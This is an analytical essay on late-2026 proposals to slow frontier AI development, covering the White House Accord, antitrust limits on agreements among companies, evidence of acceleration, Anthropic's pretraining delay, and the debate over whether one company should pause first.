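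In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that the companies are inventing the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

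This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. A leader who fears AI can also believe that his own company should be the one to build it, and write rules that reflect that belief.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, companies signed with President Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, including ordinary chatbots.

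On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

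The Accord sets no limit on speed, so a company can satisfy its auditor and still train models as fast as its chips allow. Gan expects the Accord to have little effect on speed.

Audits could still make a later agreement on speed easier to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing needs early warning of cheating, which an auditor could provide by examining training plans, but not by checking only that a company had a safety team and a list of procedures. An auditor chosen by the company might also be as lenient as New York's garages.

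Because the Accord is voluntary, it has no fines for companies that miss a deadline. Companies still have a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. But that pressure depends on what officials want, and they also want American companies to stay ahead of China.

### How competition law treats an agreement to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids US competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release no stronger models before a certain date, a court might see the pact as a restriction on supply, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less.

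Wanting to protect the public is a weak defence under US competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The court said that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should take the argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow development for safety reasons would be making much the same argument.

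Regulators have also taken action against companies that agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements left the public with dirtier air, whereas an AI slowdown is meant to protect the public. That difference might persuade a regulator not to bring a case, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

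The law leaves companies other ways to slow down:

- One company can slow down on its own, because the ban covers agreements. Sacks's challenge therefore faces no obstacle in competition law.
- Rivals can lobby together for a law that limits all of them. US courts protect joint lobbying even when the resulting law would reduce competition.
- They can share safety research or develop common tests. Courts generally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition.
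- A company can pause publicly and wait to see what its rivals do. If each rival makes its own decision, they have no agreement, although regulators may be suspicious of announcements that look like offers to competitors.

Government approval also has to take the right legal form. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved, so signing the Accord with the president would not make a private agreement on speed legal. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had considered using against Anthropic, might help. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the government would have to find a threat to national defence and supervise the agreement.

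Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. Both can be right, because a company can improve its own safety without an exemption but might need one to agree with a rival on when to train its next model.

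### Whether anything slowed

By early December, the parts of Amodei's plan that least affect speed had advanced furthest:

| Proposal in September | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Working at Anthropic; agreements signed at OpenAI |
| Common safety standards | Voluntary Accord, with standards for internal controls due in January |
| Limits on speed in democratic countries | No common limit |
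| Coordination with China | A hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay matters more for pacing than a small redaction because rivals need to learn quickly if a company starts racing.

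Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI documented GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, after scrapping GPT-6.1. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

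But releases are a poor test of whether the September call had any effect, because companies may have started work on these models before it. A company that slowed its research in September might not release noticeably fewer models until the following year.

Research data show that AI progress was speeding up before the call. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would have predicted a slower fall.

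This is strong evidence of acceleration at one company, but much weaker evidence that the company ignored the September call, since the faster trend began months earlier. To test whether the call had an effect, METR would need to compare the rate of progress just before September with the rate some months after it.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed also predates the call, because it covers models as of July. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the researchers credited help from AI for much of the gain.

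The clearest slowdown since September is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Even a complete six-week stop would not cancel out METR's estimated acceleration, because a company moving at twice its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would still make about 77% more progress than it used to make in a full year.

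Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between training runs and be using its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably speak out if the pause were fake. The METR staff inside Anthropic could help answer the question by comparing the new date with the company's earlier plans and reporting how it used its computers during the pause.

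Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, Ortutay reports, whereas AI stocks had fallen in September after the leading companies all talked of slowing down. Investors may worry more about a slowdown across the industry than about one company's six-week delay, so they could resist a common rule even if they tolerate a short pause.

### The law Amodei asked for in November

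*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Unlike the Accord, which has no power to block models, the law would let the government block the training or use of a model that passed a danger threshold unless its developer had made matching improvements in safety and security.

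In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. These positions count against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking protection would usually want a single weak federal law and protection from lawsuits. But they are only positions in an essay, and how hard Anthropic lobbies for them once Congress has a bill would be better evidence.

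### Whether one company should pause first

Without a law, a company that wants a slowdown has to decide whether to go first. Alexander argued against going first in *Against SURA*, an essay that started a long dispute in November. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, companies that take AI risk seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

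Alexander would prefer a pause by everyone, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen, so he wants to keep Plan C as a fallback. In Plan C, the more careful companies would build up as large a lead as they could, then pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous. They would use the lead to make one AI system safe and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. If the careful companies stopped now, they would have no lead to use. Alexander also thinks SURA makes even Plan A less likely.

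Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports him with an economic argument. Safety measures are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them, and the leading companies would lose both if they paused. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes an immediate pause less urgent. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

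Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends the temporary pause described in the first section, in which the company continues safety and product work and chooses what to stop. It could stop only its largest training runs, or also stop smaller experiments in capability research. A company can define such a pause around its existing teams, which is easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry, and adjust the definition later with other companies and governments.

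An example shows how much the type of pause matters. One commenter on Anthropic's delay imagined an 80% chance that AI goes well if a careful company leads, and 60% if a rival does. Suppose also that the chance is 90% if everyone pauses, and 78% if the careful company pauses briefly, nobody follows, and it resumes with a smaller lead. If *q* is the probability that rivals follow, a permanent stop beats racing when

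90*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80

or when *q* is more than two thirds. A temporary pause beats racing when

90*q* + 78(1 − *q*) > 80

or when *q* is more than one sixth. Someone who thought rivals had a one-in-three chance of following should therefore reject a permanent stop and support a temporary one.

The numbers are invented, but they make it easier to see where Alexander and Irving disagree:

- Permanence. Alexander's main target is a stop that continues even if rivals race on. Irving defends a pause that ends if they do. He says Alexander admits deep in his essay that he is attacking a weaker version of the idea.
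- Rivals' response. Irving gives more weight to the possibility that a pause will cause others to pause. The recent evidence is thin. Anthropic kept going when OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks in the summer, but OpenAI was dealing with an accident and had not invited anyone to join it.
- The value of a lead. Alexander's plan depends on a careful company having enough time at the end to make its AI safe. If a short pause used up most of that time, the 78% in the example would be too high. At 70%, a temporary pause would need a one-in-two chance that rivals follow.
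- The kind of promise companies can keep. A company could promise to pause if its rivals do, as Anthropic did in June. Irving doubts that this is any easier to obtain than an actual pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

Irving's own plan has a similar difficulty, since a company that has paused must still judge whether its rivals are responding. But it can do safety work while the evidence is unclear, whereas a company that has promised to stop only when others do keeps racing.

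Other writers question whether Plan C would work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month when its models reach the most dangerous stage it can still control. If that is right, racing now would gain very little time for safety later. Amodei's remark that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart also suggests that the final pause would be short unless several companies joined it.

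In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C has the same logic as a crude demand for American dominance. In both cases, people decide they are the good side and speed up so that the bad side cannot win. If several companies reason this way about each other, they all race, and each can describe its own racing as a safety measure. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer that a pause among the most careful companies is his second choice, after a pause by everyone. Alexander accepts that these companies might fail to agree on one.

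Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. He agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for a global pause to fail, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks researchers who quit and explain why can help bring a pause about, while Alexander worries that the careful companies would lose those researchers.

Anthropic's November delay follows part of Irving's plan, since the company set its own terms and moved staff to safety work while it kept selling its products. But Anthropic departs from the plan by tying the restart of training to its own progress on safety rather than to whether OpenAI, Google or SpaceX also slow down.
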